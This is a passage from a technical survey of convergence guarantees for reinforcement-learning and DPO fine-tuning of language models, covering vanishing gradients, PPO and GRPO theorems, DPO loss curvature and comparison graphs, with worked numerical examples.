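These numbers don't predict how many steps a language model would need, because a tabular policy learns about each answer separately. With one good answer and one bad one, each starting at 50% probability, raising the good answer to 90% takes 17 steps. If a million equally good answers share half of the probability and a million equally bad ones share the rest, raising the good answers' total to 90% takes about 17 million steps. A network shares its weights across answers, so a step that favours one good answer can favour similar ones too. Tabular theorems leave out this effect, which can also raise the probability of bad answers that resemble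 a good one.

### Problems that take exponential time

Convergence can be extremely slow even from a harmless starting point. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a chain of decisions with at most three actions in each state. Training uses exact gradients, starts from equal probabilities for all actions, and gives every state the same chance of being the starting state. Bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07 nevertheless takes at least

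(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂H)) steps

where S is the number of states, H is roughly the number of decisions over which later rewards still count, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The delay compounds along the chain, because each main state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 steps, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

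Li, Wei and colleagues designed this problem to be hard, so text generation may not behave the same way, though it also involves a long series of choices and a delayed reward. Treating a whole answer as one action removes the series, but K is then the number of possible answers, which makes the bound of Mei and colleagues uninformative.

### Rewards that barely vary

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gradient for a prompt is small whenever the policy's answers earn similar rewards, even if those rewards are poor. One example is a policy that gives good answers with low probability. The size of the gradient is at most 6LMs^(2/3), where L is the answer length, M is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers. This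 bound holds for any network that produces its token probabilities with a softmax.

The policy gradient formula explains this, because r − r̄ is zero for every likely answer when they all earn the same reward. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the formula gives a tighter bound, √2·LMs. Neither bound determines how small s must be before training stalls, since that depends on M and on the other prompts in the batch.

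Razin and colleagues looked for stalled training in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low average rewards with almost no variation. On NarrativeQA, one of the three, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 gave at most 0.05. With supervised training on example answers first, the reward reached 0.54. A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled prompts, led to 96% of the reward reached with the full phase.

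Poor exploration could also explain such failures, since a policy learns nothing from good answers it never samples. To test this, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks small enough to compute exact gradients instead of estimating them from samples. They first trained models to spread their probability over several labels per input, then rewarded a single label, which for some inputs lay outside the original set. On those inputs, reward maximization progressed very slowly even with exact gradients, while supervised training succeeded quickly. They used the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients, but this doesn't solve the problem because Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which prompts with varied rewards still outweigh the others.

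The reward model partly determines how much rewards vary. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that raising expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the reward under the initial policy. Cutting v by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound only tenfold, but in the two-answer case the actual time grows like 1/v.

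For tabular policies, they also prove that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The accurate model may give nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, while the inaccurate one may score one good answer much higher than the rest.

To test this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, they used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference labels from it and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. The other five correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, after normalization to a common scale. Training on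 the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the other five. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The sample is small, and the negative correlation is largely due to the model built to be accurate but have low variance. High variance also speeds up training towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highly. In longer runs with learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

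### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the policy's probabilities change as the parameters move (theorems on bilevel reward learning make assumptions about the same matrix). For a tabular policy and one prompt, the update is

π_new(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(η(r(a) − r̄))

In the two-answer case, the good answer's log-odds now rise by ηΔ at every step, no matter how unlikely that answer is. Agarwal and colleagues prove that reducing the shortfall to ε takes at most 2H²/ε steps, regardless of the number of states or answers. The theorem assumes that the exact expected reward of every choice is known.

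When the values are estimated, their bound gains two error terms, one from limited samples and one from values that the chosen model class cannot represent. The second term is multiplied by a coverage number, which is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often training starts there. For a language model, a state is a prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. If training always starts from a bare prompt, this ratio is infinite.

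*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by letting the policy continue partial answers from a dataset. The resulting policy provably does at least as well as any policy the dataset covers, up to an error that shrinks with more data. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and accurate regression for both rewards and values. It relies on natural policy gradient, but the experiments use PPO, which Chang and colleagues describe as a scalable approximation to it.

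Few developers could run natural policy gradient itself, because the exact update requires inverting the Fisher matrix, which has about 5 × 10^19 entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that the method's fast convergence helps explain PPO's success. But Razin and colleagues showed in 2023 that PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round of updates, so it vanishes there wherever the ordinary gradient does. A theorem about natural policy gradient is therefore weak evidence that PPO escapes a flat region.

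### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples a batch of answers and reuses it for several updates. It clips the objective to remove the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward at each point in an answer. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse all of these parts together in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They show that the average squared gradient after T updates is of order T^(−2/5) if the learning rates shrink on a set schedule, the batches grow and the policy stays increasingly close to the one that generated the batch.

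This guarantees only a small gradient. In the two-answer case, a policy that gives the good answer with a probability of one in a million has a squared gradient norm of about 2 × 10^(−12). Ignoring constants, the bound allows a run to stay stuck there for about 10^29 updates.

The assumptions are demanding too. The critic must be able to represent the true values exactly, and its loss must satisfy gradient domination in the region that training visits. Every relevant action must have a probability of at least p_min, and the bound contains 1/p_min² unless a tighter limit on how far probabilities change can be verified. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, p_min is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 2.5 billion. The analysed algorithm also omits the usual normalization of the critic-based reward signal. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural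 PPO, and their experiments use small tabular problems.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proved that a variant of PPO reaches global optimality with neural networks. The variant replaces PPO's gradient steps with mirror descent, which is related to natural policy gradient, and then fits a network to the result. The errors depend on the network's width and on how long each fit runs.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the group average works almost as well as using the true average reward. For a group of G answers, the extra squared error in the gradient shrinks like 1/G², while the unavoidable part shrinks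 like 1/G. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used groups of 64.

An accurate estimate of a tiny gradient is still tiny. If the good answer has a probability of one in a million, 99.994% of groups of 64 answers contain only bad ones, and their estimated gradient is exactly zero. GRPO also gives every token in a longer answer the same credit. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that this equal credit makes gradients increasingly sparse during training when only the final output earns a reward. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems, they found that the gradient matrix had an effective rank of about 2, whether groups contained two, four or eight answers.

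Zhou, Ye and colleagues bound the final policy's shortfall by assuming bounded rewards, smoothness, and gradient domination with one constant μ for all parameters. Bounded rewards are realistic here, since the usual scores for correctness and format total at most 2. Zhou, Ye and colleagues point out that gradient domination is weaker than strong concavity, but Mei and colleagues show by example that no single μ works for an unrestricted tabular softmax policy.

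Restricting the parameters to keep the good answer's probability at or above one in a million doesn't help much. With two answers, μ could then be at most about 10^(−12), and the theorem's decreasing learning-rate schedule would have to start above 5 × 10^11.

The main analysis also omits three parts of standard GRPO: dividing by the standard deviation, reusing samples for several updates, and the KL penalty. An appendix restores them and contains proofs about the gradient error and parameter convergence. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the expected gradient much larger when good answers are rare. In the two-answer case with very large groups, the gradient rises from π(1 − π)Δ to √(π(1 − π)). If Δ = 1 and π is one in a million, that is an increase from about one in a million to one in a thousand. The division also changes the objective. Zhou, Ye and colleagues cite a proof by Davis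 and Recht that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the expected reward.

Without gradient domination, theorems again guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) contains such a theorem for Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The average squared gradient falls as 1/√T over T updates, faster than in the PPO theorem. Ignoring constants, ruling out a policy stuck at a probability of one in a million would still take about 10^23 updates.

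## When does gradient descent on the DPO loss provably converge?

Gradient descent provably reaches the minimum of the DPO loss, if one exists, when each answer's score is linear in the parameters, because DPO is then a form of logistic regression with a convex loss. This condition holds for tabular policies and for log-linear policies, which score a whole answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model generates one token at a time, which makes the loss non-convex even if training changes only the last layer. For such models, the general convergence theorems guarantee only that the gradient becomes small.

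### The curvature of one comparison

The loss for one recorded pair is ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), where the margin u depends on the parameters θ. The slope of ℓ is −σ(−u) and its second derivative is σ(u)σ(−u), so the chain rule gives

gradient = −σ(−u) ∇u

Hessian = σ(u)σ(−u) ∇u∇uᵀ − σ(−u) ∇²u

The first term of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the logistic loss. In a direction v it equals σ(u)σ(−u)(v · ∇u)², which is never negative. The second term comes from the curvature of the margin and can have either sign. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same expression, with ∇²u written as β times the difference between the Hessians of the two answers' log-probabilities.

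In a tabular policy, the log-probability of an answer is its logit minus a normalizer, log Σ e^(θ_b), which sums over all answers to the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same normalizer, so it cancels and leaves

u = β(θ_w − θ_l) − c

where the constant c comes from the reference policy. The same cancellation happens in a log-linear policy, where π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) for a fixed feature vector ψ. If z = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) is the difference between the two answers' features, then u = βθ · z − c. In both cases the margin is linear in the parameters, ∇²u is zero, and the loss is convex.

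### Rates for log-linear policies

Suppose the loss has a minimizer at finite weights. With a small enough step size, gradient descent on a smooth convex loss never moves farther from a minimizer, so the margins stay within some range. If every margin u stays between −5 and 5, σ(u)σ(−u) is between about 1/150 and 1/4. The curvature of the loss is then between about β²λ/150 and β²Λ/4 in every direction that affects the margins, where λ and Λ are the smallest positive and the largest eigenvalues of the average of zzᵀ over the recorded pairs.

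The loss therefore satisfies gradient domination along the whole path, with L/μ of about 38Λ/λ. If Λ is 100 times λ, about 3,800 steps are guaranteed to shrink the loss gap by a factor of 2.7. β² cancels from L/μ, so a small β does not increase this step count as long as the step size grows like 1/β².

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) states a convergence theorem for log-linear policies. The theorem assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1, that the true reward is linear in known features, and that the length of the weight vector is bounded. If a gradient step takes the weights past this bound, the algorithm moves them back within it. After t steps on n comparisons, the squared error of the weights, measured in the directions the data cover, is at most a constant times (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. With 60,000 comparisons and β = 0.1,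 this error bound takes 600,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7.

The dependence on n appears to be an artifact of the proof. In the matching theorem for reward fitting, Nika and colleagues obtain the factor 1/n by bounding the squared gradient below by a positive constant everywhere within the weight limit. This bound fails if a minimizer lies inside the limit, because the gradient is zero there. Such a minimizer exists, for example, when the data contain only one pair and two labellers disagree about it. Geometric convergence doesn't require the bound. The curvature argument above proves it whenever a finite minimizer exists, with a rate that depends on n only through the eigenvalues.

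Other theorems assume strong convexity, which requires positive curvature in every direction. *TPO* (2026), which studies a DPO variant designed to withstand changes in the data, derives a minimum curvature of κ_β λ. Here κ_β is a lower bound on the logistic loss's curvature when margins stay below a cap, and λ comes from an assumption. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses strong convexity, smoothness and bounded parameters to compare how many steps DPO needs from two starting points. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimizer by at most 1 − ημ.

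Strong convexity never holds for an unrestricted tabular policy, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the policy. For a log-linear policy, it requires feature differences that span all the dimensions of the weight vector, so there must be at least as many comparisons as weights. A new last layer with 4,096 weights on top of frozen features can meet that requirement. A policy with 7 billion weights would need at least 7 billion comparisons, even if its margins were exactly linear in them. Gradient domination doesn't have this problem, because directions that leave every margin unchanged don't affect it.

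### Choosing pairs for speed

Shi and colleagues bound the error in reward differences by 0.588^T after T steps for a tabular policy trained with exact gradients on uniformly drawn pairs. This bound falls below 0.01 after nine steps.

The rate is geometric because no single step size suits every pair. For a pair with true reward gap d and a small error e in the margin, the gradient with respect to the margin is about σ(d)σ(−d) · e. With rewards between 0 and 1, σ(d)σ(−d) ranges from 0.197 for pairs with the largest reward gap to 0.25 for pairs with equal rewards. A step size that exactly corrects the pairs with equal rewards leaves part of the error in pairs with unequal rewards.

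The mixed samplers of Shi and colleagues compensate by drawing pairs with a large reward gap d more often. The reciprocal of σ(d)σ(−d) is 2 + e^d + e^(−d), so mixing two kinds of pairs gives the right proportions. Some pairs are drawn uniformly, and in the others the sampler picks one answer with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r), where r is the true reward. With a matching step size, the error cancels to first order and the new error is at most half the square of the old one, so convergence is quadratic, as in Newton's method. Starting from 1, the bound falls to 0.5, 0.125, 0.008 and 0.00003 in four steps.

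A sampler that uses the true rewards requires knowing in advance what training is supposed to find. Shi and colleagues therefore also prove quadratic convergence for a sampler that uses the rewards implied by the current policy.

The small number of steps hides the cost of each one. An exact gradient uses every pair of answers, and the 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens form roughly 10^940 pairs. The step size also has to grow in proportion to the number of answers, because each answer appears in only a tiny share of the pairs. (The experiments of Shi and colleagues with language models use sampled answers and a neural network, so the theorem does not cover them.)

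*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) replaces the exact gradient with steps on one sampled pair at a time, starting from a uniform reference policy. Each step uses the pair's true preference probability and a learning rate tuned to that pair, which makes the two answers' reward errors equal. If a prompt has K possible answers and the sampler picks pairs uniformly, each step reduces the variance of the errors by a fraction 1/(K − 1) on average, so a 2.7-fold reduction takes about K steps. A quiz question with four options needs only a few steps, but a prompt with 10^470 possible answers needs about 10^470. The whole run is therefore infeasible for such a prompt, even though sampling makes each step feasible.

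In all these theorems, the sampler is chosen for speed alone, which is safe only if it doesn't change the loss's minimizer. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the minimizer is independent of the sampler under the Bradley-Terry model, but that this may not hold without it. Suppose answer A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, while B beats C in 90%. No set of rewards fits all three numbers. If C rarely appears in the data, DPO mostly fits the comparison of A with B and ranks A first. If nearly every pair includes C, DPO sets A's reward about 0.4 above C's and B's about 2.2 above C's, so it ranks B first.

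Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. For any number of answers K above two, there are consistent preferences under which the best answer can end up at any rank from first to K − 1, depending on the sampler. Gradient descent can converge quickly in all these cases, but to different policies.

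### The comparison graph

In practice, labellers compare only some pairs of answers. The data for a prompt form a graph, with a node for each answer and an edge between any two answers that labellers have compared. For a tabular policy at the start of training, every margin is zero and the Hessian is a constant times the graph's Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue is zero, because adding the same number to every logit does not change the loss. The second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the algebraic connectivity, is positive only if the graph is connected. The largest is at most twice the maximum degree, which is the largest number of edges at any node.

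The ratio of the largest to the second-smallest eigenvalue takes the place of L/μ. The table gives this ratio at the start of training, assuming labellers compare each selected pair equally often.

| Pairs that labellers compare | Number of pairs, 11 answers | L/μ, 11 answers | Number of pairs, 1,000 answers | L/μ, 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer with every other | 55 | 1 | 499,500 | 1 |
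| One answer with each of the others | 10 | 11 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Each answer with the next one in a chain | 10 | 48 | 999 | about 405,000 |

Measuring a large reward gap takes far fewer comparisons with a chain of answers, but gradient descent is slowest on this design. Each gradient step passes information only between neighbours, so a correction at one end takes many steps to reach the other. If the graph is not connected, gradient descent can still minimize the loss, but the data contain no information about the reward difference between answers in separate parts.

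*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO* (2025) proves a geometric convergence rate for a policy that shares parameters between prompts. The rate depends on the algebraic connectivity, the maximum degree and the condition number of the matrix of query embeddings. A query embedding is the vector h that the model uses to represent a prompt, and the condition number is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The theorem assumes a finite sample of comparisons and realizability, which holds, for example, when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in the representations. Under these conditions, the learned reward differences also converge to the true ones.

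This parameterization is closer to a language model than a table is. A language model computes the logit for each item v it can output as the dot product w_v · h of the item's unembedding vector w_v and the vector h, so changing w_v changes that item's logit for every prompt. A tabular policy can adjust each logit for each prompt separately. The 2025 theorem drops this assumption of independent logits.

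If every prompt has the same comparison graph and only the unembedding vectors change, each eigenvalue of the Hessian at the start of training is a constant times an eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian times an eigenvalue of the average of hhᵀ. Embeddings with a condition number of 10 therefore contribute a factor of 100 to L/μ. With the chain of eleven answers, L/μ is about 4,800. Prompts with nearly parallel embeddings slow training because the model has to learn different preferences from small differences between the vectors.

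The nodes of the graph are still whole responses. This setup matches the last layer of a language model when an answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For longer answers, the term with ∇²u reappears.

### Writing token by token

A language model computes the probability of an answer as a product over tokens. Suppose that training changes only the last layer, and let h_t be the hidden vector that the frozen layers compute from the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of the answer. Then

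log π(y|x) = Σ_t [w_(y_t) · h_t − log Σ_v exp(w_v · h_t)]

where v runs over the vocabulary. Each token has its own normalizer. The two answers share normalizers up to and including the first token at which they differ. After that, the model computes them from different prefixes, and they no longer cancel.

The second derivative of each normalizer is a covariance matrix C_t, which measures how much the last-layer features vary when the next token comes from the model's own distribution. The Hessian for one comparison becomes

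σ(u)σ(−u) ∇u∇uᵀ + βσ(−u) (Σ C_t over the preferred answer − Σ C_t over the rejected answer)

The preferred answer adds upward curvature to the loss, and the rejected answer subtracts it. The loss for supervised training on the preferred answers alone would still be convex in the last layer's weights.

A model with a single trainable weight shows what can go wrong. Its vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and its answers have two tokens. The first token is always a coin flip. After an initial a, the hidden feature is 1 and the model writes a second a with probability σ(θ). After an initial b, the feature is 2 and the probability is σ(2θ). If labellers prefer the answer aa to the answer ba, the margin is

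u = β log σ(θ) − β log σ(2θ) − c

The loss has a maximum at θ ≈ 0.88 and falls on both sides. If the reference model has θ = 0.5, gradient descent lowers θ without limit and the loss goes to zero, though both answers become ever less probable. If the reference model has θ = 1, gradient descent raises θ without limit, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls only from 0.693 towards 0.684. Exact gradients and a small step size don't change this, because the starting point determines which way θ moves.

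Reducing β makes the second term of the Hessian larger relative to the first. Since ∇u is proportional to β, the first term scales with β² and the second with β. For each pair, the first term gives curvature only along ∇u, so 60,000 pairs give curvature in at most 60,000 independent directions. A network with 7 billion weights therefore has billions of directions in which the first term is zero, and nothing there offsets negative curvature from the rejected answers.

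In DPO, the weights on both terms go to zero together as the margins grow. The ratio of the second weight to the first is 1/σ(u), which stays between 1 and 2 for positive margins, so fitting the data better doesn't make the second term negligible relative to the first. In least-squares regression, the corresponding term is weighted by the residual, so it does become negligible once the model fits every example.

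The second term cancels in one special case, when the policy matches every true preference probability. If labellers choose the first answer of a pair in a fraction P of many comparisons, the weight on ∇²u for that pair averages to σ(u) − P. At such a policy these weights are all zero, so the loss is flat or curves upward in every direction at that point. This requires realizability and many labels per pair. With only one label per pair, P is 0 or 1, and the weight is never zero at a finite margin.

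*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) derives learning guarantees for gradient descent on the last layer when the preferences concern behaviours or personas and are sufficiently distinguishable. How fast the model learns depends on how distinguishable the embeddings of preferred and rejected examples are, because the first gradient step moves the weights along the average of ∇u. This average is large when the differences between preferred and rejected examples point in a common direction and small when they cancel out. When a dataset mixes several kinds of preference, training also prioritizes some over others.

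### What smoothness alone guarantees

Smoothness gives a guarantee about the gradient even without convexity or gradient domination. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) uses this kind of guarantee for training on preference data that stay on many users' devices. Its policy is log-linear at each step of a trajectory, which for a language model means at each token. Even this simple policy has different normalizers after different prefixes, so its DPO loss is not generally convex. The target in its theorems is therefore a point where the expected squared gradient norm is at most a chosen ε.

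Jiang derives an explicit smoothness constant L from the length H of a trajectory, β, a bound on the gradient of each step's log-probability, and a rate that describes the dependence between steps. A cruder constant follows directly from the Hessian. If all features have length at most 1, ∇u has length at most 4βH, and the difference between the two sums of covariance matrices has size at most H. Hence

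L ≤ 4β²H² + βH

For answers of 100 tokens and β = 0.1, this gives L ≤ 410, so step sizes below about 0.005 are safe. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 40,000. The bound grows with the square of the answer length because the gradients of all the tokens can point in the same direction.

The DPO loss starts at log 2 and cannot go below zero. By the descent lemma, gradient descent with step size 1/L and exact gradients therefore reaches a squared gradient of at most ε within 2L · log 2/ε steps. With L = 410 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 5.7 million steps. But a point with such a small gradient can still have a loss far above the lowest achievable value. In the single-weight example, training starts at θ = 1, where the squared gradient is about 0.000002. The starting policy already meets the theorem's target, even though its loss is 0.693 and other weights bring the loss arbitrarily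 close to zero.

Distributed training needs further assumptions. Jiang assumes that the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance, and that the average squared difference between one user's gradient and the overall gradient is at most κ². In the federated version, each user's device takes several steps on its own data before a central server averages the parameters. The convergence rate depends on how much preferences differ between users, how many local steps each device takes and how often the devices communicate. Jiang also proves lower bounds showing that the dependence on preference differences and the number of local steps cannot be removed. In the version without a server, the rate depends on how well the network connects the devices.

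*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) bounds the smallest squared gradient norm along a run of ordinary DPO, again with an explicit smoothness coefficient. It also gives a smaller bound for a sampling scheme that favours pairs that have large margins and that the current policy already ranks as labelled, and concludes that such pairs speed up convergence. The smaller upper bound is only suggestive evidence, because the scheme could still converge more slowly than ordinary DPO.

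Increasing H is not enough to extend an explicit smoothness constant to a transformer. If training changes earlier layers, the logits are no longer linear in the parameters, so ∇²u also contains the logits' second derivatives. Jiang states that neural policies require additional assumptions about the Hessian and the covariance of the features, but expects the qualitative conclusions to carry over.

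Jiang's assumption bounds the gradient of the log-probability on average over trajectories from the current policy, but the DPO gradient comes from recorded answers, which the policy may seldom produce. A log-linear policy with bounded features avoids this problem because its gradient is bounded for every answer. A neural network needs a bound that also holds for the recorded answers, and the size of that bound in real transformers is a separate question.

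### One best policy, many stationary points

Some papers claim more for neural networks than convergence to a small gradient. In *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) train a model to fill gaps in mathematical arguments, proofs and programs. A symbolic verifier checks the candidate passages, and DPO trains the model to favour those that pass. They state in an appendix lemma that the DPO loss has a unique stationary point θ*, and in a proposition that T steps of stochastic gradient descent bring the loss to within order 1/√T of its value at θ*.

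The lemma's proof shows that the RLHF objective has a unique best policy, because the KL term is strictly convex in the policy's probabilities. It does not establish the lemma's claim that the best parameters are also unique. The difference matters because gradient descent moves the parameters, which determine the network's policy in a complicated way.

The two-layer network with u = θ² shows why the step fails. Suppose labellers prefer the first of two answers 73% of the time, so that the best margin is 1. The slope of the expected loss with respect to θ is

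2θ · (σ(θ²) − 0.73)

The stationary points are θ = 1 and θ = −1, which give the same optimal policy, and θ = 0, where the policy has learned nothing and is not optimal. In a transformer, many more parameter settings give the same policy. Swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward layer, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged, and 10,000 units can be ordered in more than 10^35,000 ways.

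Even for a tabular policy, the lemma's formula would not describe the result of this training. The formula assigns a reward of 1 to passages that pass the verifier and 0 to those that fail. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a passing passage would then beat a failing one in 73% of comparisons, but under the verifier's labels it wins every time. These labels push the margins up without limit, so the loss has no finite minimizer.

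Cheng and colleagues derive their convergence rate from theory for smooth, possibly nonconvex losses, but that theory bounds the gradient, not the loss gap. Bounds on the loss gap in terms of the distance from θ₀ to θ* are typical of convex problems. The smoothness claim also lacks support, because their assumption limits how fast the logits change with the parameters, not how fast the logits' gradients change. For instance, sin(1000θ)/1000 has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative as large as 1,000. For the convergence theorem, the appendix cites Theorem 4.7 of a work that its bibliography lists as the InstructGPT paper, which reports experiments on RLHF.

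None of this counts against DPO as a training method. Adding DPO after supervised training raised accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, from 49.8% to 52.7%, though the theorem doesn't explain this improvement.

A condition on the margins could let the argument for policies carry over to parameters. The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through the n recorded margins, and it is convex in those margins. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇u of the n margins with respect to the parameters. If the smallest singular value of J is at least s > 0, the loss's gradient with respect to the parameters is at least s times as long as its gradient with respect to the margins. Any stationary point in the parameters then minimizes the loss over all possible margins.

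A network with 7 billion weights trained on 60,000 comparisons has enough parameters for this to be possible. In the single-weight example, J has one entry. It is zero at the maximum of the loss and approaches zero again as θ grows, which is where training from θ = 1 gets stuck. A proof must therefore show that the singular value stays away from zero throughout training, not just that it is positive at the starting weights.

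## Does minimizing the DPO loss give the policy that RLHF seeks?

Minimizing the DPO loss gives the policy that RLHF seeks if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data determine every preference probability, and the policy class contains the optimum. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a flexible policy can keep lowering the loss by widening its margins, and no minimizer exists. If the policy class is too limited to represent the true reward, a minimizer can exist, but it depends on how often labellers compared each pair and can have a lower reward than the reference policy.

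### Three conditions for equivalence

Suppose labellers prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability P, and the dataset contains unlimited labels for this pair. The average loss is P·ℓ(u) + (1 − P)·ℓ(−u), and its slope with respect to the margin u is σ(u) − P. The minimum is therefore at u = log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds of the preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the reward gap r(x, y) − r(x, y′). A tabular policy can match every gap at once, so β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which is the formula for RLHF's optimal policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalence in this setting.

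Labellers don't have to compare every pair of responses, as long as the comparison graph is connected and each compared pair has enough labels to estimate its preference probability accurately.

The Bradley-Terry condition can fail even when people rank answers consistently. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 73% of comparisons. The first two results imply a reward gap of 2 between A and C, so A should beat C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best DPO can do is predict 66%, 66% and 80%. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such violations by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of answers, where the Bradley-Terry model requires a total of zero. If all probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, they prove that the achievable loss exceeds the ideal by at least a constant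 times the average squared total, however large the network. (Preferences that run in cycles also break the rule.)

RLHF with an equally flexible reward model would result in the same compromise, because it minimizes the same logistic loss over the same reward gaps. The two methods can therefore give the same policy even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the reward they both fit then doesn't reproduce those preferences.

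### One label per pair

If all the labels for a pair agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite. Azar and colleagues point out that the best policy for such data never gives the rejected answer, whatever β is. Every pair with only one label meets this condition. With three labels per pair and a true probability of 80% that one answer is preferred, all three labels agree 52% of the time.

A short calculation gives the speed at which the margin grows. Take one labelled pair, a tabular policy and gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The preferred answer's logit rises at the rate βσ(−u) and the rejected answer's falls at the same rate. The margin is β times the difference between the logits, minus a constant, so

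du/dt = 2β²σ(−u) = 2β²/(1 + e^u)

Multiplying by 1 + e^u and integrating from u = 0 gives

u + e^u − 1 = 2β²t

For large t, the exponential dominates the left side, so the margin grows like log(2β²t) and the loss, about e^(−u), falls like 1/(2β²t). Each halving of the loss takes twice as long as the one before, whereas under geometric convergence every halving takes the same time. The geometric rates for log-linear policies don't apply here because they assume a finite minimizer.

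The table shows the case β = 0.1. The last column gives the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one.

| Time t | Margin u | Loss | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 1 | 0.31 | 22,000 |
| 420 | 2 | 0.13 | 490 million |
| 7,600 | 5 | 0.0067 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 1.1 million | 10 | 0.000045 | 3 × 10^43 |

If people prefer the first answer 80% of the time, the optimal RLHF policy under the true reward has a margin of log 4, about 1.39, which multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the first answer over the second by about a million. DPO trained on a single label passes that margin at t ≈ 220, and the margin keeps growing. How far the policy ends up from the reference therefore depends on when training stops as well as on β.

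An unrestricted reward model trained on the same label would also diverge. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, summarize a related result by Fisch and colleagues from 2024. DPO's implicit rewards, β log(π/π_ref), tend towards infinite size, and the resulting policies often give even the preferred answers almost no probability, which is an extreme form of likelihood displacement. Suppose the reference policy finds both answers equally likely and β = 0.1. A policy that gives the preferred answer a probability of 10^(−10) and the rejected one 10^(−60) has a loss of about 0.00001,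 yet nearly all its probability is on answers that nobody compared. Gradient flow on a single tabular pair never reaches such a policy, because it raises the preferred answer's logit, but a network that shares weights between answers can, as in the earlier single-weight example where both answers became ever less probable.

### A finite target for the margin

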